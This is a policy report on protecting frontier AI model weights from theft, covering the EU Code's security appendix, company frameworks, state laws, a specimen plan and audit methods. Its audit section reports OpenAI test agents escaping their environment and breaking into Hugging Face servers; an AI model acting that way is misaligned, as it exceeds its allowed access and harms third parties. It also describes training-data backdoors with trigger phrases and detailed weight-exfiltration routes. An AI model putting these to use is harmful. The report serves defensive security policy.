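Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties security to thresholds of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with a cyberattack. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the April version raised the standard for models with a high risk of misuse to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The EU minimum and RAND's third class cover the same attackers, but the company did not call its standard SL3. The label probably means that it has adopted only some of RAND's SL3 measures.

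The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. The company reasons that some protections reduce the risk to society only if every relevant developer adopts them. That is largely true, since a thief who wants any frontier model will choose the least protected one. But if two rivals each measure themselves against the other, neither has to improve. The company's reasoning better supports a legal minimum that applies to both.

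Anthropic's recommendations go further. Version 3 of its voluntary safety policy was published in February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders, that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and that the policy names SL4. The industry recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

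In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider the errors a significant safety risk for that model but wrote that the same level of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Outsiders have little to check these statements against. Lisa Thiergart, who works on a draft standard for SL5, noted in a talk published as *Security* that developers do not publicly state which level they have reached. She added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 requires a developer to store weights only on servers, so any company that still allows this falls short of SL2, whatever other protections it has.

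These accounts do not show that any leading developer has reached SL4. Most of the companies' published commitments cover attackers up to about the third class, which leaves out the states that have the most to gain from a theft.

### How the duty should rise

Few people would demand SL5 for a model that can only write emails. The EU Code lets developers stage security measures as a model's capabilities grow, and the Security Goal must account for both current and expected capabilities. Expected capabilities matter because a developer can train a stronger model in months, while a secure building takes years to construct.

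A rule that takes effect only after a test result will therefore often come too late. Google DeepMind carries out its main assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external release, when the weights already exist. It uses lighter checks to decide whether later versions need another full assessment. To allow for delays, the company sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level, and it may apply protections early.

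European regulators could use another part of the Code for this purpose. When a developer divides a risk into tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain its assumptions. It must then give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the document containing the estimate. If a company expects to cross a threshold in eighteen months but its secure facility will take three years to build, the regulator can see the problem before the model exists.

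Capability should not be the only trigger for stronger protection. A model that a developer never sells may be the most attractive target. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unreleased system that Anthropic calls "Model 2". It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A thief who copied it would gain a research assistant that competitors could not buy.

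### When the duty should end

Under the Code, a developer must protect a model until it has securely deleted the weights or they are publicly available for download. A model is also exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, because stealing a model adds no danger if anyone can already download a better one.

How soon that happens depends on the capability measured. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

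A model might finish training on 1 October 2026 and lead on every measure when it goes on sale on 1 January 2027. If both gaps hold, an open-weight model would match its overall performance around 1 April and its cybersecurity skill between 1 July and 1 August. Counting from the end of training, the duty would last about six months if judged by overall performance and nine to ten months if judged by cybersecurity skill. In practice it would last slightly longer, because the open-weight model has to be better, not just equal.

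If the exemption depended on overall performance, the developer could drop its protection in April. For the next three or four months, a thief could still steal a hacking tool stronger than anything available to download, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption.

The Code does not state whether the closed model must be inferior overall or in each capability. The comparison is with a single version of a single open-weight model, so a developer cannot combine one open-weight model's ability in biology with another's in hacking. The best reading is that the duty continues as long as the closed model leads every open-weight model in any capability that could cause large-scale harm. The Code lists four risks of this kind: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A lead in poetry or translation should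 not count, because the duty would then almost never end.

Under this reading, developers would have to compare their old models with new open-weight ones in several dangerous fields, and there may be no good estimate of the gap in biology or manipulation. When the evidence is unclear, keeping the protection for a few more months is a small burden compared with the harm of removing it too soon, since the developer has already built it.

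Companies' own policies may not track offensive hacking, the capability that matters most here. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic's policy gives four threats a formal chapter and rating, and that offensive hacking is not one of them. Yet the commentary identifies hacking as the biggest cause of change in the whole report, including the appendix on weight security.

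The exemption, read literally, also has a loophole. It covers any model whose weights are "publicly available for download", whether or not the developer meant to release them. If thieves posted one company's best model online, every competitor with a weaker model could claim the exemption the next day. This makes some sense, because the harm would already have happened. But a court order might remove most copies within a week, so a regulator should wait to see whether the model remains available.

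By the time an open-weight model catches up and the duty to protect the old model ends, a frontier developer will usually have a successor to protect. The methods behind the old model may also still be secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them. A sensible developer would therefore delete weights it no longer needs.

### Whether to require defence against states

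The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its contributors include security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), the first draft of the plan, was published in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research and whose models would be worth more used internally than sold.

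The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as secure buildings, special hardware and staff vetting. For example, a developer has to influence chip design early. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip makers do not plan for attackers with physical access to the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open:

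- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers;
- whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material hidden in training data;
- whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state.

If developers cannot secure the links, they would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. That might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

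A major drawback of SL5 is that it would slow developers down. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Protecting training methods to the same standard would be even harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to involve isolated offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The financial cost is less clear, and a government should ask for an estimate before it writes SL5 into law.

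A company has little commercial reason to pay for the last layers of protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, recommends public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI developers and could profit from such spending. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with the conflict in mind.

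A few experts told RAND that no system, however well funded, could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 would stop everyone. Past breaches support the pessimists. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, whose defenders had more experience of spies than any AI company has. States can also reuse tools across operations, so each new theft costs them much less than the first.

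The other objection is that defences take too long to build. Security work that finishes in 2029 will not protect the models of 2027, and a developer that slows its research to do that work may lose the lead it wanted to protect.

These are good reasons not to promise that a model is safe from every state, but weaker protection still helps because each level reduces the number of operations that can succeed. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, and a developer at SL4 should stop most of them. To steal that developer's weights, a state would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target.

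Delaying theft also helps because the weights lose value over time. Suppose a developer faces a 10 per cent chance of theft each month, and better security cuts it to 3 per cent. Over the ten months in the example above, the chance of at least one theft falls from 65 per cent to 26 per cent. Over five years, it would be 84 per cent even with the better security. Partial protection therefore works well for a secret that only has to last until open-weight models catch up, but badly for one that has to last for decades.

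The argument is weakest for models that can do AI research, the kind the SL5 Task Force worries about. A thief may use such a model to build a better one, so the value of the theft can grow even as the stolen weights become outdated. For these models even a few months matter, and a 26 per cent chance of theft may be far too high.

A government could therefore require protection against RAND's third class of attacker now, as the EU Code in effect does, and set a date for SL4 at the companies with the most capable models. It could also require those companies to begin the slow work for SL5, especially on buildings, chips and vetting, because a developer that starts only when it needs SL5 will be years late. It need not require anyone to operate at SL5 yet.

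Some of the protection would have to come from the government, because a company can make theft harder but cannot threaten a foreign government with consequences. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority, ahead of any technical defence.

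## What a model-weight security plan must contain

A developer can write its security plan once it knows which attackers it has to stop. The most detailed official list of measures is Appendix 4 of the EU Code of Practice. Auditors should use the official text, available through the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, because other copies do not always match it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the same security appendix as the version Samwald and colleagues issued in July 2025, but its appendix on comparing models is worded differently.

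Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective with at least one measure. For example, the objective might be to account for every copy of the weights, and the measure might be a secure register. Before a model goes on sale in the EU, the developer must send the AI Office a report that describes its Security Goal and security measures and explains how the measures meet the goal.

The list begins with ordinary office security: a second proof of identity at login, filters for suspicious emails, rules on USB drives and prompt software updates. It also includes "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the company, so an intruder who gets into one laptop must pass another check at each step towards the weights. A developer that lacks these basics should put them in place before it buys more advanced protections.

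### Finding every copy

A developer usually has many versions and copies of a model. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A run that saves one every two hours for 90 days produces 1,080 checkpoints. The developer later adds fine-tuned versions, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, backups, and copies on the machines that serve customers. A thief needs only one, and a late checkpoint in a forgotten folder may be almost as good as the finished model.

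The plan therefore starts with a register. The Code describes a "registry of all devices and locations" that store weights, which is looser than its objective of accounting for all copies. A developer could list a data centre without knowing how many copies it holds. A useful register has a line for each copy, with its version, location, the person responsible for it, the reason for keeping it and the deletion date.

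The register also has to be accurate. Software can search the company's storage every night for very large files and report any missing from the register. The developer should guard the register closely, since a thief could use it to find the weights. Deleting old checkpoints is probably the cheapest measure in the plan, because the developer no longer has to protect them.

The Code calls for access controls on every device that stores weights, and for an alert when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device. An unmanaged device is one whose settings the company does not control, such as an engineer's own laptop. An alert may arrive after the copying has begun, so a careful developer also blocks the copy.

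### Protecting the weights in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles the weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. The Code specifies at least 256-bit security, which means about 2^256 possible keys, too many for an attacker to search. Because a thief will look for the key instead, the Code requires developers to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them separately from the rest of the machine and can withhold them if someone has altered the machine's software.

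AES-256, a common cipher for stored files, meets the 256-bit figure. But two machines must agree on a key before they can send each other an encrypted file, and common methods for that step offer only about 128-bit security. That is still far too strong to break by guessing, so the shortfall is more a compliance problem than a practical weakness. Even so, the plan should name the algorithm used at each step, because after the December disclosures about weaknesses in current cryptography, a developer needs to know quickly which of its systems to change.

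Chips cannot run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The Code allows this only for legitimate use and only in non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The main difficulty is preventing accidental copies. When a program crashes, many systems save the contents of memory to disk for debugging, and the saved file may contain decrypted weights. The plan should record that the developer has turned this feature off.

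Even in working memory, anyone who controls the machine can normally read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It usually works as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. It takes a digital fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it.
3. A separate key server compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
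4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key to the protected area, and the program loads the weights.

An administrator who looks at the machine's memory then sees only scrambled data. But if a flaw in the approved program lets it send weights out, confidential computing does not stop it. The protection also depends on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needed physical access to the server.

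The Code therefore also covers physical access to data centres. Only people who need to enter a data centre may do so, and the developer must regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people and devices. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and, at one gigabyte per second, would fill in about 33 minutes. Many developers rent their data centres, so the technicians best placed to open the machines work for someone else. The plan must cover those technicians, and the contract with the landlord must bind them to the rules.

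### Who and what can reach the weights

Researchers seldom need the raw weights file. They may want to send the model questions, retrain it on new examples or study its internal calculations, and the company can provide a narrow tool for each task that returns only the result. The Code calls this hardening the interface. It also requires a security review, by people or automated tools, of any software that can access the weights.

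The developer must limit how many people can bypass these tools, but the Code gives no maximum. A company can let 400 people bypass them and still call the number limited. A plan should therefore state how many people can bypass the tools and the maximum allowed.

The Code also requires developers to authorise each person and program explicitly and to check the list at least every six months. Suppose 200 people have access and 40 of them leave or change jobs during a year. If the company removes access only at its six-monthly reviews, those 40 keep it an average of three months too long, so at any moment about ten people can reach the weights without needing to. Under a better plan, the company removes access on the day someone leaves or changes jobs and uses the reviews to catch mistakes.

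The Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. The systems matter because an administrator who can grant permissions can grant them to himself. The checks can miss people who become a threat after they are hired. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began copying files in 2022, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. The Code does not state how often to repeat the checks, but it requires training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats.

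The Code also counts AI models as insiders, so the developer uses a sandbox to run any code that a model writes. The sandbox can be a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and has only the connections the developer gives it. It should have no route to where the weights are stored. Engineers often open extra connections to make a model more useful, so the plan should specify who may approve one and when it closes.

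The last measure in this group protects the model from sabotage. An attacker who plants text in the training data may be able to give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase. Developers can record where each batch of data came from, take a digital fingerprint when it arrives, and check before training that nobody has changed it. These checks catch tampering inside the company, but not text that was already malicious when the company collected it. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. Finding 250 documents among many millions is hard, and the Code requires only that developers check for "indications of tampering".

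### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

The Code lists output rate limiting as one way to stop weights from leaving a developer's systems. It works because weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

| Outgoing speed | Two bytes per parameter | One byte per parameter |
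|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 93 days |

The right-hand column matters because a thief can round the model's weights before sending them. A model stored at half the precision usually works almost as well and takes half as long to send.

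A limit on transfer speed mainly gives the security team time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, a thief gets about 108 gigabytes a day, or 5 per cent of the file. If the team stops the transfer on the third day, the thief has at most a sixth of the weights, which is of little use alone. Without monitoring, the limit would only delay the outside attackers in the Code's minimum, who have several months.

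Customer traffic makes the limit harder to set. Suppose a developer runs its model on 1,000 servers, each producing 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token. Each server needs only 0.16 megabits per second to send its answers, but all the servers together send 160 megabits per second. An intruder who controlled all of them and replaced the answers with weights could take the whole model in about 28 hours without exceeding normal traffic, so a limit of 1 megabit per second on each server would not stop the theft.

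The developer can compare the amount of outgoing data with the text it has billed to customers. If an alarm goes off when the two differ by more than 1 per cent, a thief who stays within that margin gets 1.6 megabits per second and needs about 116 days to take the weights. The thief could also disguise the weights as answers to an accomplice's account. At four bytes per token, that would take 500 billion tokens and, at $10 per million tokens, lead to a $5 million bill that the accounts department might notice.

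A network limit doesn't prevent every theft. An employee can carry a drive out of the building. An attacker can steal a short training method, or use the model from inside the company and take only the results. Developers also have to move weights between their own data centres, which would take more than two weeks at 10 megabits per second. Most will therefore need a faster route for approved transfers, and an intruder will look for it. A plan that gives a limit should also list the exceptions to it.

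### Three ways to write the duty

A legislator who wants developers to do all this can name the measures, name the result, or require developers to describe what they do.

If a rule requires developers to encrypt stored weights, they know what to buy, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But a developer with poor security can comply and still leave the key in a folder that 500 employees can open.

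A rule that requires developers to prevent unauthorised access to the weights prohibits keeping them in a shared folder, even if the company encrypts them. It also leaves room for better methods in future. But compliance is hard to verify. A developer with weak security can say that it knows of no theft and hire a consultant to argue that its unusual arrangement is adequate. A regulator without skilled staff may discover the weakness only after a theft.

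A duty to describe security measures is the easiest kind to comply with. A developer with weak security can publish a sentence such as "We protect our model weights with industry-standard encryption and access controls." That may well be true, and it commits the developer to so little that it is hard to violate.

The Code combines the first two. It lists measures but allows substitutes that achieve the same objective, if the developer justifies them to the AI Office. Following the whole list is not always enough, because the measures must also meet the Security Goal.

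A substitute measure may face a higher standard than the listed measure it replaces. For copying to unmanaged devices, the stated objective is "prevention", but the listed measure includes only access controls and alerts. A developer that adopts the listed measure meets the requirement, while one that uses its own method must show that the method prevents copying. Cautious lawyers will therefore probably advise their clients to follow the list, even where a newer method would work better.

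The Code also uses the words "as appropriate" for several expensive measures, including confidential computing. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to reduce the risk, by means that at least match best practice, which makes it difficult for a weak developer to treat the words as permission to skip those measures. Applying this definition requires someone at the AI Office to know what best practice is.

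In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. Both steps would help, because without skilled staff the freedom to substitute mostly benefits companies with good lawyers, and without updates the named measures will become outdated.

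### What the state laws require

The state laws take the third approach and partly remedy its weakness. The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. California's law has the same clause, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs slightly in requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject.

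All three laws require a developer to follow its own framework, so a company that publishes a limit of 20 people with direct access breaks the law if it gives access to 60. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers, which has revenue of $500 million.

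This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a general promise is much less likely to lead to a penalty than a precise one. New York's "in detail" requirement should reduce the problem, because the state can also penalise a document that does not comply. Nobody yet knows how much detail is enough, since the clause (reproduced in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

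A developer can also lower its own standard. It may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For example, it could raise a limit from 20 people to 60 in March and publish the justification in April. The laws do not require the justification to be convincing, though publishing it may embarrass the company.

The public version of a plan should omit some details, because the full plan would help a thief. The three laws allow a developer to remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A sensible public version might state that outgoing data is limited but leave out the figure. A developer with weak security could use the same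 permission to hide that it has no limit, so auditors need the unredacted text.

The Illinois act sets no minimum safeguards, and its framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee, 2026) goes further than the text supports when it describes the act as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that claims protections it doesn't have could face consequences.

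### The gap left by "unreleased"

None of the three states defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether a model's weights are still unreleased once the developer sells access to the model through an API, since customers never receive the weights.

A developer with weak security would argue that a model's weights count as released once customers can use the model. The laws give this reading some support, because they require the developer to publish the model's "release date" before or when it offers the model to others. On this reading, the framework could describe strong protection during training and leave out the years when copies of the weights sit on thousands of machines that serve customers.

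The better argument is that the clause refers to unreleased model weights, and selling a model's answers does not release its weights. The laws use a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so the drafters could have written "undeployed models" if they had meant that. The laws also define catastrophic risk to include risk from storing a frontier model, whether or not it is on sale. A court would probably accept this reading, but developers should not have to rely on a court to learn whether they must protect their main product.

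The Code also uses "unreleased" in its appendix without defining it, but the meaning is easier to work out there because the duty to protect a model lasts until the developer deletes the weights or anyone can download them. A state could remove the ambiguity by defining weights as unreleased until the developer makes them available for public download.

The state clauses also have a smaller gap, in that they cover modification and transfer but not use. They would not apply to an employee who secretly runs an unreleased model on the company's own machines without copying or changing it. The same laws use the broader phrase "unauthorized access" when they define a critical safety incident. The Code covers unauthorised access as well as theft.

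### What developers disclose and what NIST recommends

Anthropic gave one of the fuller public accounts in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to its Claude Opus 4 model. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, a list of approved programs that may run on staff computers, and early limits on outgoing data. The company said it wanted to use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage, but it did not publish the limits.

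OpenAI said in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that held its research weights, and that this storage was not directly exposed to the internet. It also said that its research network could send data only to listed destinations. Such a list works well alongside a limit on transfer speed, because a thief then needs a route out of the network as well as enough time to copy the weights.

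Both companies describe approval by a second person, which goes beyond the Code's list in Appendix 4. But their accounts contain hardly any numbers, so an outsider cannot tell whether 15 people have access or 500. The accounts are also one to two years old and describe how the companies protected much weaker models than those of late 2026.

In the United States, guidance from the standards body NIST could give the state laws more substance. Each large developer has to describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework. In July 2024, NIST published a supplement to its guide on secure software development, SP 800-218A, for companies that build generative AI and large general-purpose models. It recommends that developers:

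- give each person and program only the access to weights that its work requires;
- monitor weights for theft and unauthorised changes;
- keep weights separate from training data;
- add encryption, digital signatures, approval by several people or networks with no outside connection, in proportion to the risk.

The supplement is voluntary and gives no figures for things like the speed of outgoing data. It addresses many of the same topics as the Code, so a developer that sells in both markets can write one plan that refers to both documents.

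NIST has also been working on material that is easier to audit. In August 2025 it proposed five "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. One of them is for AI developers. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A compliance officer should look for later versions before citing either, and a plan should give the version and date of any NIST document it relies on.

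### A specimen plan

Larkfield AI is an invented company. It sells API access to Lark-2, a trillion-parameter model that runs on 1,000 rented servers, and is training a successor, Lark-3. The confidential version of its plan might look like this.

**Larkfield AI: model-weight security plan, version 3, 1 December 2026. Owner: chief security officer. Approved by the board.**

| Subject | What Larkfield does |
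|---|---|
| Weights covered | Every copy of Lark-2 and Lark-3, including checkpoints, backups and compressed versions, until deletion or public download |
| Attackers | Ten professionals with €1 million and several months; insiders, including executives and AI models. The plan is not designed to stop a leading state's intelligence service |
| Register | One line per copy. A nightly search of all storage looks for unlisted copies. Engineers delete checkpoints after 30 days unless two managers sign an exception |
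| Storage and transport | AES-256 for files; Annex A lists every algorithm and the time needed to replace it |
| Use | Decryption in working memory only; crash files disabled. Confidential computing on all Lark-3 servers and 600 of the 1,000 Lark-2 servers |
| Buildings | 31 named people may enter the server halls. Guards search for unknown devices every week |
| People | 14 people can read raw weights; the maximum is 20. Each use needs a second person's approval. Access ends on the day a job changes, with a full review every three months. Background checks at hiring and every two years |
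| Outgoing data | 1 megabit per second from weight storage, or 185 days for a full copy. An alarm sounds if customer traffic exceeds billed text by 1 per cent. Transfers between sites use one fast link, which two people must unlock |
| Running models | Code written by a model runs in a virtual machine with no route to the weights. Extra connections close after 24 hours |
| Training data | Source and fingerprint recorded on arrival; fingerprint checked again before training |
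| Departure from the Code | Keys are in separate locked hardware, not in each server's Trusted Platform Module. The hardware releases a key only to a server that has proved which software it is running |
| Testing and incidents | Outside attack test every year; security team on call at all hours; Annex B gives the response plan |
| Known gaps | 400 Lark-2 servers lack confidential computing; the finance director has approved replacements by 30 June 2027. The landlord vets technicians at the second site; Larkfield takes over by 31 March 2027 |

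The row on known gaps may be the most useful, because it lets the board see what risk it has accepted and gives an auditor two dates to check. The public version can leave out the details if a company worries that admitting a weakness invites a penalty.

Larkfield's numbers are illustrations and would not suit every developer. A company with a more dangerous model might want confidential computing on every server before it sells anything. One that mostly does research might find that quarterly access reviews aren't worth the effort if it already removes access promptly. Other developers can still copy the form of the entries, because someone could check in a day whether the company is doing what most of them say.

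### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

A plan that repeats the Code's phrases almost word for word is a bad sign, because a company that has done the work will have described its own machines. A plan that lists no exceptions is also a bad sign. Every real network has some, such as an old server that cannot run the new software or a team that needs special access for a month, so the company either did not look for them or did not record them.

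The register is a good place to test this. A company in the middle of a training run creates new checkpoints every day, so a register that has not changed for weeks is probably wrong. A round number of copies is also worth questioning.

"Larkfield will explore confidential computing" is not a commitment, whereas a figure such as "600 of 1,000 servers" can be checked. A deadline that moves back six months in each new version suggests that the work has not been funded. Comparing the plan with the budget and staff list can also reveal promises that the developer cannot keep. For example, a security team of three cannot provide round-the-clock monitoring, because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time staff.

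Sometimes a plan is written in good faith, but the people it depends on have never read it. If the engineer who runs the storage system doesn't know the limit on outgoing data, someone may have removed it to move a large file quickly.

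## How to check that a developer follows its plan

A regulator needs a way to compare a developer's security plan with the systems it describes. For example, a hypothetical developer, Larkfield AI, promises in its plan that no more than 1 megabit per second will leave the storage that holds its weights. If an engineer lifted that limit to move a large file, the regulator could not tell from the plan.

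### Six ways to check one promise

| Check | How it would test Larkfield's limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The security chief signs a statement that the limit is in place | Anything the chief doesn't know or prefers to hide |
| Document review | An official reads the plan, the network settings and the list of exceptions | Recent changes, and connections that nobody wrote down |
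| Outside audit | An independent firm samples a year of settings and interviews the engineers | Faults outside the sample or outside the audit's terms |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors pick a server and watch someone try to send a large file from it | Whatever happens after they leave |
| Penetration test | Authorised attackers try to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights | Routes they had no time or permission to try |
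| Staff report | An engineer tells the regulator that the limit has been off since March | Faults that nobody notices or dares to report |

Audits and inspections usually rely on samples, which can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 1,000 servers still save crash files, which its plan prohibits. An auditor who examines 25 servers at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the 20. The auditor would need to examine about 140 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A program that reads the crash-file setting on every server would do better, provided the auditor runs it and the list of servers is complete.

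A penetration test comes closest to measuring security directly. The testers might start from an ordinary employee's laptop and try to reach a dummy file. The developer learns whether they succeeded, how long they took and whether its security team noticed.

If the testers fail to break in, that is only limited evidence of good security, because they have much less time than a serious attacker would. Under the EU Code, a developer should be able to stop at least a team of ten professionals working for several months. If that means six months, the team has 260 person-weeks. Four testers hired for three weeks have 12, less than 5 per cent of that. Giving the testers network diagrams and a working password partly makes up for the shorter time. If they do break in, the developer can hardly argue that its security is adequate.

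Government testers can imitate a foreign intelligence service better than most private testers can. Mitch and colleagues note that the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already run such tests for defence contractors free of charge, and propose the same for frontier developers. One drawback is that the government would then hold a record of how to break into each company.

Employees sometimes know things that the other checks would miss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its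 newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, it did not mention the warnings.

### Verification in older industries

American health care shows what can happen when a regulator relies on self-reports. The medical privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Mitch and colleagues write that in the law's early years, the health department mostly let these organisations assess their own security and seldom audited one without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records.

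The department then struggled to keep up with complaints and breaches, which rose sharply between 2010 and 2023 while its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent. At one point it had 60 investigative staff, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations.

The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit of a sample found that some did not require a second proof of identity at login and others handled known software flaws badly. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win a contract.

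Unlike these organisations, frontier developers are so few that a modest team could visit each one every year. They also have large security departments, so they are less likely to break a rule through ignorance, but they still have a reason to overstate how good their security is.

Outside auditors can fail too. Shops that accept payment cards must meet the card industry's security standard, and many prove it partly with automated scans. Researchers found that some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security flaws received certificates. A regulator could guard against this by building a practice network with twenty planted faults and checking how many each auditing firm finds.

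If a frontier AI law has an expiry date, checks on developers could end when it expires, as they did in the chemical industry. A federal anti-terrorism programme required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to write security plans that met 18 goals, such as deterring theft. Federal auditors worked through the plans with each site. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such plants. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the inspections, and CISA lost the power to enforce it.

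Nuclear power has the strongest system of the group. Operators report security problems and performance figures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which concentrates its inspections on plants with serious or repeated trouble. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the commission to stage mock armed attacks on plants at least every three years. No plant can run without a licence, so the threat to suspend its licence is serious. No American state has that kind of power over an AI developer's security.

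### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The steps below follow the bill as the Illinois Senate passed it, so a compliance officer should check the details against the signed act.

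1. **Hiring.** From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models.
2. **Access.** The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted framework. The developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
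3. **Report.** The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must explain material deviations, assess internal controls, and describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest.
4. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
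5. **Storage.** The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The ban on financial interests removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Only a handful of companies will need this audit, so an audit firm that loses one client may lose a large part of its business, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The Illinois General Assembly could have required developers to change auditors every few years, or had the state assign them. It also did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm may sell a developer security advice and then audit that developer a few months later.

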